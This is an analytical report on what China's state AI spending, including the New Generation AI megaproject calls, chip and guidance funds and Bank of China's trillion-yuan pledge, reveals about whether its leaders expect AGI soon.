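# What China's AI spending shows about whether its leaders expect AGI

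## How does the Chinese state spend money on AI?

China's government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a strategic technology since 2017, when the State Council, the national cabinet, set out to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since then ministries, cities, state-owned companies and state banks have committed hundreds of billions of yuan to chips, data centres, research and start-ups (seven yuan make roughly one US dollar). China's leaders rarely say in public what they expect AI to become, and the targets they publish are mostly about use. According to SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan*, the State Council wants applications such as intelligent terminals and agents to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government might set such targets whether it expects AI to be a very useful tool or much more than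 that, so analysts have looked to the spending for evidence of what China's leaders expect.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Many people think AGI is possible some day, so in this report, expecting AGI means believing it will arrive within years rather than decades. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used much the same test in early 2025, when it staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China is racing to build AGI.

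Official Chinese statements about AGI are hard to interpret because the standard term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean merely "general-purpose AI". In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In English that reads like a commitment to AGI. A couple of months later, an opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, cited the meeting and contrasted the term with specialised AI, describing a system that can do several kinds of task and a technology still in its early stages. As ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out, party media often clarify major announcements this way. But an opinion piece is not a Politburo ruling, and human-level AI was a common topic that spring, so the members may have had both meanings in mind.

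### Who decides and who bears the loss

These are the main public bodies involved:

- The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, approves national plans and oversees the ministries' budgets.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner and steers large infrastructure projects.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes policy for manufacturing, telecoms and chips.
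- The Ministry of Finance controls the central budget and puts the state's capital into funds and banks.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology plans national research programmes.
- Local governments, from provinces down to city districts, run their own funds and subsidies and borrow for their own projects.

Central research budgets are the simplest way these bodies spend money. Ministries choose the topics and scientists apply for grants, so the treasury bears the whole loss if a project fails. The sums for AI have been modest. ChinaTalk puts the best-known programme, the AI "megaproject", at about $300 million, divided among dozens of small projects.

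National investment funds buy shares in companies. Central ministries set up each fund and define its purpose, and managers pick the companies. If the companies fail, the fund's owners, mostly the finance ministry and other state institutions, lose their investment. The two funds most relevant to AI are the third phase of the national chip fund (Big Fund III) and the much smaller national AI fund, which MIIT and the finance ministry set up in January 2025. Less than a year later, the NDRC and the finance ministry added a 100 billion yuan venture capital fund for a wider range of technologies, including quantum computing and biopharmaceuticals.

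Most of the state's venture money is held at lower levels, in guidance funds. These funds invest public money, often through other funds, to draw private capital into industries the government favours. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts the capital committed to them over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan for all industries, and finds that nearly a quarter of the money went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. National managers usually let regional funds or private venture capitalists choose the companies.

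The local treasury then shares the loss with the other investors. Hefei, in eastern China, is often cited as a success. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* describes how the city's investment vehicle began with 10 million yuan in the memory-chip start-up ChangXin in 2016 and took the same downside risk as private shareholders, years before the company raised $8.6 billion on the stock market. Other cities have done worse. IANS's *China tightens oversight of over $3 trillion private fund sector*, which relays an analysis by CNBC, describes officials without investment expertise who put large sums into a handful of firms. Many had turned to start-ups for returns because the property slump had cut their revenue, a motive unrelated to AGI. In June 2026 the State Council's general office issued guidelines to strengthen supervision of government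 funds and those of state-owned companies, as Xinhua reported in *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026).

Private investors have become scarce in China. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that the research firm Zerone tracked in Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to Chen (2026) in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. It is therefore ordinary for a Chinese AI company to have a state investor.

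State-owned companies also invest their own money. Their executives make the decisions under the state's oversight as owner, and the company absorbs losses before the state does. China Mobile and the other telecoms operators build much of the country's computing infrastructure this way. The insurer China Life committed nearly 5 billion yuan to a new semiconductor fund, City News Service reports. Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader* reports that municipal companies in Guangzhou alone oversee more than 500 funds, and that AI is one of the main targets for nearly 200 of them, which have a combined size of over 160 billion yuan.

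Bank credit is a far larger source of money. The six biggest state-owned banks made more than 9.4 trillion yuan of new loans in 2025, for all purposes from factories to farming (Jiang, 2026, *Trillions in credit flow to back quality growth*). Bank staff approve each loan, but officials steadily press them to favour priority industries, and the central bank refinances some of that lending. If borrowers default, the losses come first out of the bank's profits and capital. The finance ministry backs the banks, and it put fresh capital into several of the big ones in 2025 (Du, 2025, *China’s Capital Infusion Into Big Banks Signals Bold Gov’t Action on Economy*).

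Governments can also borrow directly. Beijing sets the bond quotas, central and local planners choose the projects, and central or local taxpayers repay the debt. Most of this borrowing has little to do with AI. Zhang (2026), in *China accelerates project funding as policymakers seek to stabilize infrastructure investment*, reports 800 billion yuan for major national projects in 2026 and more than 570 billion yuan of local special-purpose bonds in June alone, all for infrastructure in general. Some of that money may fund data centres, alongside railways and reservoirs.

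Finally, some cities subsidise computing by issuing vouchers that may cover part of a company's bill for renting processing power. Local officials set the terms, and the money comes from the local budget and, like a grant, is not repaid. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists subsidised computing among the measures likely to speed up Chinese AI, though it calls the distribution of chips to companies wasteful.

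Some of these channels are better evidence than others of what China's top leaders believe. Central officials decide the purpose of a national research programme or a national fund. A loan officer in Shenzhen wants the loan repaid and a city fund manager needs to earn a return, so their choices are weak evidence of what the Politburo expects.

### Reading the headline figures

A fund's stated size is usually its registered capital, the sum its owners have pledged. They may pay it in over many years, and the managers need more years to find companies worth investing in. A fund's target capital also includes money that nobody has yet pledged. IANS gives the guidance funds a combined target of more than 11 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, while Wang counts 7.7 trillion as committed. The two counts may cover somewhat different funds, but at least part of the gap is probably money that was targeted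 but not pledged. Companies have received less than either figure.

Totals also cover several years, while budgets and company accounts are annual. A fund that invests 100 billion yuan over a decade spends an average of 10 billion a year, which is the figure to compare with another country's yearly spending.

A grant of 100 million yuan costs the state the full amount, while a loan of the same size is repaid with interest unless the borrower defaults. The public cost of the loan is the risk of default plus any discount on the interest rate. If the rate is one percentage point below the market's, the discount is worth 1 million yuan a year. Banks also report credit lines, which allow a company to borrow up to a set limit, but the company may not use the full amount.

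Some of the totals that Chinese governments announce include money they hope to raise from others. Guangzhou launched an AI fund of 20 billion yuan, but Macao News reports that the city and its districts will together contribute at most 40 per cent, or 8 billion yuan. The city hopes to raise the rest, much of it from private investors. It expects a return of at least 4 per cent a year, which is an unusual condition for a long-shot bet on AGI.

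The same money can also be counted in two funds. The national AI fund has about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from Big Fund III, whose registered capital is 344 billion. Adding the two gives 404 billion but counts most of the 60 billion twice. The national venture capital fund poses the same risk. Wang reports that it set up three regional sub-funds of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each. Adding these to the parent fund's 100 billion gives at least 190 billion, but some of that may be counted twice because the parent exists to invest in funds like these.

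### The Bank of China pledge

One announcement illustrates nearly all of these problems. In January 2025 Bank of China promised the AI industry "no less than 1 trillion yuan" (about $140 billion) of support over five years. The bank is a state-controlled, listed commercial lender, separate from the central bank, the People's Bank of China. But ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race* made the lender's business plan sound like a national appropriation, and Wccftech's *As DeepSeek Rocks the Western Tech Moat, China Pledges 1 Trillion Yuan* presented the money as new funding from China itself.

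The pledge did have political backing. According to ChinaTalk, officials from the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry attended the launch, along with the heads of China Mobile and Zhipu AI, a leading developer of large models. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, described AI as a pillar of national security and named computing centres as a priority. So some of the money was clearly meant for the kind of infrastructure an AGI effort would need.

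Bank of China's trillion-yuan plan covers chips, data and algorithms, but also the use of AI in robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy", the official name for drones and other low-flying aircraft. The total combines equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. The bank risks its own capital when it buys shares, but investors supply most of the cash when it arranges a bond issue. Insurance pays out only after a loss, yet the bank may count the full value covered toward the trillion. Bank of China's *2025 Annual Report* measures its "green insurance" that way, at more than 590 billion yuan.

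Spread evenly, the pledge comes to 200 billion yuan a year. Bank of China's progress figures, from the annual report and *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*, do not look like a steady build-up from zero.

| | End of June 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI companies served | more than 2,300 | 4,460 |
| Credit | more than 400 billion yuan | 545.6 billion yuan |
| Equity, bonds, insurance and leasing | about 82 billion yuan | 123.5 billion yuan |

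Five months after the launch, the two kinds of support already came to more than 480 billion yuan, nearly half the five-year total. By December they came to 669 billion. A bank could hardly find and vet that much new business in five months, so a large share was probably existing loans to customers it now classed as part of the AI industry. Bank of China had plenty of loans it could reclassify, with 2.47 trillion yuan lent to what Chinese planners call strategic emerging industries at the end of 2024. In August 2025 its branch in Guangxi, a southern region, promised 30 billion yuan of AI support over five years, according to gmt8press' *The Bank of China announced the "Action Plan to Support the Development* (2025). That sum may well be part of the bank's trillion-yuan total, so adding it would risk counting the same money twice.

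Bank of China's credit to 4,460 companies averages about 122 million yuan ($17 million) each. A few very large borrowers could account for much of the total, but the number of customers suggests that the bank is lending across an industry. ChinaTalk's Skeptic argues that Chinese state banks prefer safe, mature technologies to speculative research. The bank's mix of support is some evidence for this, since at the end of 2025 credit was more than four times the equity, bonds, insurance and leasing combined. The bank does take some risks with its own capital. In 2026 it publicised equity investments of over 100 million yuan each in a robotics firm and a quantum computing company.

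AI is a small part of the bank's lending. Even if customers had drawn all their AI credit, it would have equalled 2.3 per cent of the bank's 23.45 trillion yuan in loans at the end of 2025. The bank's green loans were nine times as large as that AI credit. In May 2026 the bank made another five-year pledge of at least 1 trillion yuan, this time to makers of drugs and medical devices, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026).

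## What would spending look like if leaders expected AGI soon?

Bank of China's pledge would make equal sense for a government that expected AGI within a few years and for one that wanted more robots in its factories. To tell the two apart, analysts need to know which kinds of spending a government would be unlikely to choose unless it expected AGI.

### From spending to belief

Analysts borrow the basic method from economics, where it is known as revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study what consumers prefer by watching what they buy, without asking them. If a shopper could afford either of two baskets of goods and took one, she revealed a preference for it. Analysts can look for evidence of leaders' beliefs in a similar way, by studying what they pay for. This helps because leaders have many reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet, and a large payment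 is harder to fake than a speech.

Beliefs are harder to infer than preferences, though. A homeowner who buys flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or she may think it unlikely but be unable to bear losing her house, or her mortgage lender may require the policy. Her uninsured neighbour may be sure the river won't flood, or may be short of money. What people buy depends on what they believe, what they want and what they can do, and an observer who sees only the purchase cannot separate the three.

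In the standard economic model of choice, described in *Rationality preferences and utility theory*, a person's constraints and beliefs determine which options she considers open, and she takes the one she most prefers. The philosopher Hausman (2000) argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that revealed preference is an unclear concept and that economists should abandon it. He thought it a mistake to demand that they avoid all mention of states of mind because these can't be observed. Anyone who infers a belief from a budget is also assuming something about the spender's goals and constraints, and should state those assumptions.

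China's chip funds are ambiguous evidence that its leaders expect AGI. Leaders who expected AGI would want more chips, but so would leaders who worried about the supply for cars, phones and missiles. ChinaTalk's Skeptic argues that narrower economic or military concerns could also justify Big Fund III. Low spending is just as ambiguous, because US export controls may stop a government that wants a giant training cluster (many AI chips linked closely enough to train one model together) from buying enough advanced chips to build one.

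The most useful evidence comes from choices that leaders who expect AGI soon would make differently from leaders who don't, even if both groups had the same goals and faced the same limits.

### Whose belief?

ChinaTalk also says that its own question, whether China is racing to AGI, "assumes a monolith where none exists". Alibaba, a private company, has pledged more than 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal. This is some evidence of what Wu expects, but very little evidence of what Li Qiang expects.

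Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have all announced AGI initiatives, but this spending may mostly reflect what provincial officials think the central government wants. Their careers depend on superiors in the capital, so a programme with "AGI" in its title is a safe choice even for officials who have no view about AGI. The Skeptic points out that the details of these initiatives emphasise healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars.

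Ministries also have their own purposes, and nobody chose the total that all these bodies spend. Even the Politburo's members may disagree, and a budget they all accept could be a compromise between a few who expect AGI and many who don't. The best evidence of the top leaders' beliefs would be a decision that only they could make, such as taking chips from several ministries and companies to supply a single project.

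### Four explanations

Leaders who expect AGI soon may race to build it. If they think the first country to succeed will gain a lasting military and economic advantage, they would accept a lot of wasted spending, because a year's delay could do far more harm than a few failed projects.

China's leaders may instead want industrial upgrading, which means using AI to make existing industries more productive and self-reliant. This strategy does not assume AGI. A good model that a million companies use does more for that goal than a slightly better one used only in a laboratory.

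A third possibility is that leaders are unsure whether AGI is coming soon and are spending a little now so that they can expand quickly if it starts to look close, without losing much if it doesn't. They could do this by supporting a few research groups, training engineers and preparing sites with enough electricity for large data centres. A leader who saw a 10 per cent chance of AGI within five years might well spend this way.

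Leaders may instead be seeking self-reliance because US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If they no longer trust foreign suppliers, they may spend heavily on domestic replacements regardless of what the chips are for.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Leaders who expected AGI would have even stronger reasons to want Chinese chips. They might also expect AGI but decide not to race, either because they fear losing control of it or because they plan to let American companies pay for the expensive discoveries and copy them later. ChinaTalk's Believer similarly argues that caution about AGI is compatible with believing in it. A government that expected AGI but chose not to race might have much the same budget as one that thought AGI was decades away, so spending is better evidence of whether China is racing than of whether its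 leaders expect AGI.

### Six tests

The table shows the spending to expect under each explanation. Frontier models are the most capable general models, and compute is the processing power used to train and run them.

| | Race to AGI | Industrial upgrading | Buying options | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very large and rising fast | Large, across many industries | Modest at first | Large, mostly for chips |
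| Concentration | A few giant training clusters and labs | Many regions and companies | Several small bets on different methods | A few makers of chips and equipment |
| Speed | Rushed, with deadlines a few years away | In step with five-year plans | Slow until the evidence changes | Faster after each new US restriction, then steady for many years |
| Tolerance of loss | High, including rival projects with the same aim | Low, since projects should pay their way | High for small sums only | High for chips, low elsewhere |
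| Frontier models or applications | Mostly frontier models and the compute to train them | Mostly applications | Mostly applications, with steady support for frontier research | Either, if it runs on Chinese chips |
| Sacrifice of other priorities | Large | Small | Very small | Moderate, as companies put up with worse or dearer chips |

The amount spent gets the most attention, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much a government should spend if it expects AGI. The research organisation Epoch AI built a model of AI and economic growth in which the best level of investment for the world in 2025 was $25 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* notes that this is far more than the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Even investors who openly expect AGI spend a small fraction of the model's figure, so spending less than that does not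 show that someone doubts AGI. A government may also spend little because private companies are already paying.

The concentration of spending is a more useful sign of whether leaders expect AGI. Training a very large model takes many closely linked chips, whereas data centres across the country can run models for factories and hospitals. Industrial upgrading therefore gives leaders little reason to put their best chips in one place. Self-reliance does lead to concentrated spending, but on chip factories, so analysts have to check what the money buys.

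Leaders who expected AGI within three years would probably not set up a fund that plans to invest over ten or fifteen. But rushed spending would be only weak evidence that they expect AGI soon, because Chinese officials hurry many projects and a new American restriction could make any chip programme urgent.

A government racing to build AGI would fund two or three routes to it, knowing that most of the money would probably be wasted. A fund's rules often show how much loss a government will accept, and the return Guangzhou expects from its AI fund fits industrial upgrading much better than a race.

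Spending on frontier models is difficult to separate from spending on applications because the same chips can be used for both. A company may use a cluster to train a new model for two months and then to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. Budgets rarely separate these uses.

The strongest evidence that leaders expected AGI soon would be cuts to railways, pensions or conventional weapons to pay for AI. Leaders who made such cuts would be giving up something they value and making enemies. When the budget is growing, a government can spend more on AI without believing very much about it. A lack of cuts would be weaker evidence that leaders don't expect AGI soon, since a rich government may be able to afford everything it wants.

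### What conviction has looked like before

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, compared three large American technology programmes in 2009. Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives these figures:

| | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Budget years | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
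|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 14 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, scores highly on most of the six tests. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, and the army tested a bomb in July 1945. Because nobody knew which fuel would be easier to produce, the army built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium reactors in Washington state at the same time. The project cost $2.2 billion in 1940s dollars, roughly fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million. In early 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially unlimited funding for the project, although they knew almost nothing about it.

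*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 per cent, would take about $122 billion a year in today's US economy. It puts NASA's total spending at the peak of Apollo at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. China's economy is worth roughly 140 trillion yuan a year, so 0.4 per cent would be about 560 billion yuan. That annual sum is well above the entire registered capital of Big Fund III, which is meant to last for many years. Berg and Ho's definition of an AI Manhattan Project also requires that the government start it and that private companies' AI resources be combined.

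A huge, concentrated programme can show that leaders are committed to a goal but leave their reasons unclear. Congress agreed to fund Apollo, for example, after the Soviet Union became the first country to send a person into space, and American leaders were convinced that they must not lose the space race. They did not need to believe that the Moon itself would transform the economy.

The energy programmes that followed the 1973 oil crisis cost more than Apollo in total, but the spending was spread over 35 years and served several goals that sometimes conflicted, including diversity of supply, commercial success and environmental protection. The intended customers were private companies. In these respects the programmes resemble industrial upgrading, and an analyst who looked only at total spending would mistake them for the largest commitment of the three.

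China's own example is "two bombs, one satellite", its campaign to develop nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. Party leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient* quotes Chinese guidelines from July 1958 that called for concentrating people, materials and money on nuclear weapons, and stated that "any other projects for our country's reconstruction will have to take second place".

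The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly. Jiao and Sun (2025), in *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*, describe a fierce argument at a defence meeting in the summer of 1961. The departments that made weapons wanted to pause the nuclear programme and work on conventional arms, while the research departments wanted to continue. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, won with the support of Premier Zhou Enlai. The foreign minister, Chen Yi, said publicly that China could do without trousers but not without the atomic bomb.

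In 1962 the Politburo set up a special commission of Zhou, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, with the power to move staff, materials and money wherever the bomb programme needed them. More than 30 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences devoted most of their researchers to the effort, according to *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025). Work on nuclear power stations, medicine and agriculture stopped or shrank. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

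Chen adds that the public wording of the 1956 national science plan referred to the peaceful use of atomic energy and left the bomb implicit. The stated purpose of a Chinese programme may therefore be incomplete, which is one reason to look at where the people and equipment go. Both histories appeared in the academy's own journal and celebrate the programme, so they may exaggerate how well it worked. Their accounts of the 1961 dispute and the neglected civilian research are more credible, because a purely flattering history would have left them out.

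The share of GDP that China spent on the bomb is much less certain than the American figures. CIA's *Cost of the Program* estimated that all of China's military and related activities might take about 10 per cent of national output, but that covers far more than nuclear weapons. Dollar estimates are also unreliable. CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* warned that what American technicians would spend to reproduce a foreign plant may have little to do with what it costs the country that built it. The same problem affects AI, because a yuan spent on Chinese chips may buy more or less computing than the exchange rate implies.

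China's motives for building the bomb resembled the self-reliance explanation for its AI spending. Jiao and Sun emphasise American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the leaders' refusal to depend on Soviet protection. A mobilisation for AI on a similar scale would therefore not by itself prove that China's leaders expected AGI. A giant training cluster would be much better evidence than more chip factories.

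These cases also have a selection problem. They are famous because the governments mobilised, so they show what conviction can look like but not how often it leads to mobilisation. Some governments have surely believed in a technology but held back because they were poor, divided or cautious.

### How much should a piece of evidence count?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, helps with this question. Evidence supports a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates of what China's leaders think.

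Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China's leaders expect AGI soon, and then learns that the government has set up a large chip fund. She thinks 90 per cent of governments that expect AGI soon would do this, but so would 80 per cent of those that don't, because they want chips for other reasons. Out of 1,000 governments like China's, 200 would expect AGI soon, and 180 of them would have a fund. Of the other 800, 640 would have one. That means 180 of the 820 governments with a fund expect AGI soon, or about 22 per cent, so learning about the fund raises her estimate by only about two percentage points.

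Suppose that, starting again from 20 per cent, she learns only that the government has no giant training cluster. She thinks 30 per cent of believers and 90 per cent of non-believers would lack one. That leaves 60 believers and 720 non-believers, so the probability falls to 60 out of 780, or about 8 per cent. The missing cluster changes her estimate much more than the fund did because believers are so much less likely than non-believers to lack one.

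But a shortage of chips could prevent believers from building a cluster. If the analyst thinks 70 per cent of them would lack one for that reason, she is left with 140 believers and the same 720 non-believers, so the probability of belief falls only to about 16 per cent. Much of the disagreement over China's missing cluster is about the 70 per cent figure, which depends on how many chips China has and whether leaders could bring them together.

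Repeated announcements can mislead an analyst who treats each one as new evidence. If she counted ten chip funds separately, using the same 90 and 80 per cent each time, her probability would rise from 20 per cent to about 45. But if all ten funds came from the same policy, she would learn almost nothing from those after the first.

The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. An analyst who began at 50 per cent and allowed for the chip shortage would still be at about 44 per cent after learning that there was no cluster. Two careful people can therefore agree about every fact in this example and still disagree about whether China's leaders expect AGI soon.

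Finding a giant state training cluster would have a much larger effect. In the version without a chip shortage, leaders who expect AGI soon would have a 70 per cent chance of having one, compared with 10 per cent for leaders who don't, so the probability that China's leaders expect AGI soon would rise from 20 per cent to about 64 per cent. If chips were scarce, leaders who expect AGI would be less likely to succeed in building one, but other leaders would also have less reason to tie up so many chips in one place. A cluster built despite a severe shortage could be even stronger evidence, because other users would have had to give up the chips.

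## What did the 2030 AI megaproject and other public research programmes fund?

Research grants are fairly direct evidence of what central officials want from AI. The best-known programme is the AI megaproject, officially "New Generation AI". It is part of Science and Technology Innovation 2030, a group of long-term national projects, each on a different technology. The Ministry of Science and Technology started the megaproject to carry out the State Council's 2017 AI plan, and invited universities, research institutes and companies to bid for funding in a series of calls.

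### The megaproject's calls

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* set out 16 research tasks for the first call and planned state funding of 870 million yuan. Seven tasks were in basic theory, including causal reasoning, games in which players have incomplete information, and new kinds of neural network. Another seven covered technologies with a clearer use, such as perception and control for unmanned craft on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The last two were for sensors and chips. The ministry wanted the new designs to overcome neural networks' dependence on very large amounts of data. That is nearly the opposite of the approach behind ChatGPT, whose developers trained a huge network on an enormous quantity of text.

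Two years later many of the subjects were more practical. The 22 tasks in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* ranged from networks modelled on the brain to cancer imaging, factory scheduling, robots for care homes and speech translation between Chinese and languages such as Kazakh and Vietnamese. One task was to develop a system for marking secondary-school exams. Its essay scores had to agree with a teacher's almost as closely as two teachers' scores agree with each other. Another was to develop general language models, but the ministry capped it at four projects, each with at most two institutions.

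The ministry sometimes used the language of mobilisation. When it opened the 2021 call, in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021), it asked applicants to bring together the country's best teams and concentrate their strength on joint research. But the accompanying guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), divided 534 million yuan among 21 tasks, including a knowledge service for farming and a system for diagnosing livestock disease.

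The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) gave large models their own task. It came out in August, more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and offered funding to as many as eight teams working on foundation models, which are large general models that developers can adapt to many uses. The teams had to support the training of models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and spread that training efficiently over a thousand linked machines with Chinese chips. Funding lasted a year at first, and the ministry would renew it for teams that did well on a common set of tests. The ministry also encouraged "disruptive" designs aimed at higher intelligence.

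In one part of the 2022 call, eight teams were to work towards the same goal, with the weaker ones dropping out after a year. A government in a hurry might well organise research this way, but the rest of the call looks much less urgent. It covered steelmaking, container ports, crop disasters, early signs of neurological disease and legislation for trustworthy AI. Theory for "more general" AI was part of a single task for young scientists, who could receive at most 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per project.

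The ministry gave nearly the same overall aim in all four guides, which was to keep AI technology advancing, integrate it deeply with the economy and society, and seize the technological high ground. Apart from the last phrase, this describes industrial upgrading well.

### Was it really $300 million?

The planned sums in the four guides make it possible to check ChinaTalk's estimate of about $300 million, spread over dozens of small projects.

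| Call | Tasks | Planned state funding | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 million yuan | 54 million yuan |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 million yuan | 25 million yuan |
| 2021 | 21 | 534 million yuan | 25 million yuan |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 million yuan | 30 million yuan |

The total is 2.44 billion yuan, or about $350 million, including $280 million from calls up to 2021. So the $300 million estimate is roughly right for these calls. Actual grants may have differed from the plans, and any other calls would add to the total.

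The ministry probably funded more projects than "dozens" suggests. The four calls contained 75 tasks, and it was willing to fund several projects for many of them. Its limits for the 2018, 2020 and 2022 calls alone add up to 152 projects. If it funded as many as it allowed, the average grant was about 22 million yuan ($3 million) in 2018 and 9 million yuan ($1.3 million) in 2020 and 2022. Most projects were to last three to five years, and up to ten institutions could share the money. The guides set out who could apply but don't name the winners. The ministry wanted companies to lead the steel and port projects, and working scientists to lead those that applied AI to chemistry, medicine or Earth science.

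State funding covered only part of the cost. In 2022 the ministry required no outside money for basic theory or for most scientific uses of AI, but nearly all other projects, including those on foundation models, had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the state. The two farming projects of 2021 had to raise four. The requirement for foundation models suggests that the ministry expected companies or local governments to want to pay for them. Even if outside money tripled the total for all four calls, that total would be only about 7.3 billion yuan, or $1 billion.

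These are very small sums for a country of China's size. Spread over 2018 to 2022, the state's share averages about 490 million yuan a year. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would take roughly 560 billion yuan a year, more than a thousand times as much.

The rules did allow some duplication. If the two best proposals for a task scored about the same but used clearly different methods, the ministry could fund both, compare their progress and then decide how to continue. This resembles, on a small scale, the army's decision to make both uranium and plutonium. But the ministry applied the same rule to port cranes as well as neural networks, so it seems to reflect good research management rather than unusual urgency about AGI.

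### What came after

The main weakness of the $300 million figure is its age. All four guides predate ChatGPT, so they show what the ministry was willing to fund when far fewer people expected AGI soon, and leaders could have changed their minds since.

Several programmes have followed the megaproject. In March 2023 the science ministry launched one for AI in scientific research, in fields including biology, drug development and new materials, according to a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* offers money for basic research on "explainable and generalizable" AI. The money is for work on large generative models and on brain-inspired and cognitive ones, as well as new uses in physics, health and materials. The mix of subjects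 resembles the megaproject's, but large models are now more prominent.

The megaproject seems to have a successor, or perhaps it has continued. In November 2025 the office of a "national major science and technology project on new-generation artificial intelligence" invited proposals for its first batch of projects that year, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). The name is almost the same as the megaproject's. The notice covers procedure, such as a rule that foreign scientists employed on the mainland may lead projects, and contains no budget or list of topics.

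The new project could be much larger than the megaproject. But even at ten times the megaproject's average, it would cost about 5 billion yuan a year, less than 1 per cent of the Manhattan-sized sum. Research grants would have to be far larger before their size alone suggested that leaders were racing.

Officials also publish lists of technical problems and invite companies and institutes to compete to solve them. One list, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, calls for a Chinese training chip that by 2027 reaches at least 90 per cent of the performance of advanced international chips on a common type of calculation. It also calls for clusters that can run large models for many users at once, and for better cooling and energy management in data centres. The two-year deadline for the chip fits a race, but it also fits a country that has lost its foreign supplier. Clusters that serve many users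 are more useful for spreading AI than for inventing it.

### Programmes with "general AI" in the title

After the Politburo endorsed *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI) in April 2023, MIIT included it in a funding round later that year, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the general AI projects were meant to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs (the chips that most AI developers use) by 2025. That is about 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips in clusters being built in the United States. It may also be less than the science ministry had wanted in 2022, when it sought a thousand linked machines, each of which could hold several chips.

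A target of 1,024 chips is reasonable for a research project but far too low for a national attempt to build AGI by training ever larger models. The list of subjects also suggests that MIIT's officials treated general AI as one of several industries that might become important, which fits buying options better than the other explanations. But the round was one ministry's response in the year of the Politburo meeting, and it doesn't rule out larger efforts elsewhere in the state.

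The city of Beijing went further. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (Heide) describes the measures on general AI and the plan for industry partnerships that the city released within weeks of the Politburo meeting. The city wanted Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre to pool computing power and subsidise it, with priority for Beijing teams developing large models. It planned to borrow more capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, and officials described the need for compute as "urgent". Nine founding members were to share training data. The city would also support research into reasoning, agents and alternative routes to general AI, and wanted work on making models follow human intentions.

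Heide calls this a clear shift towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind, and the emphasis on compute supports him. The city had recognised that large models needed more chips than its companies could obtain. His analysis also complicates the argument about the Chinese term, because the *People's Daily* piece gave it a modest meaning but the state-run *Economic Daily*, citing the same Politburo statement, defined it as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity suggest something well beyond a chatbot with many uses. Neither newspaper gave a date for when such a system would arrive.

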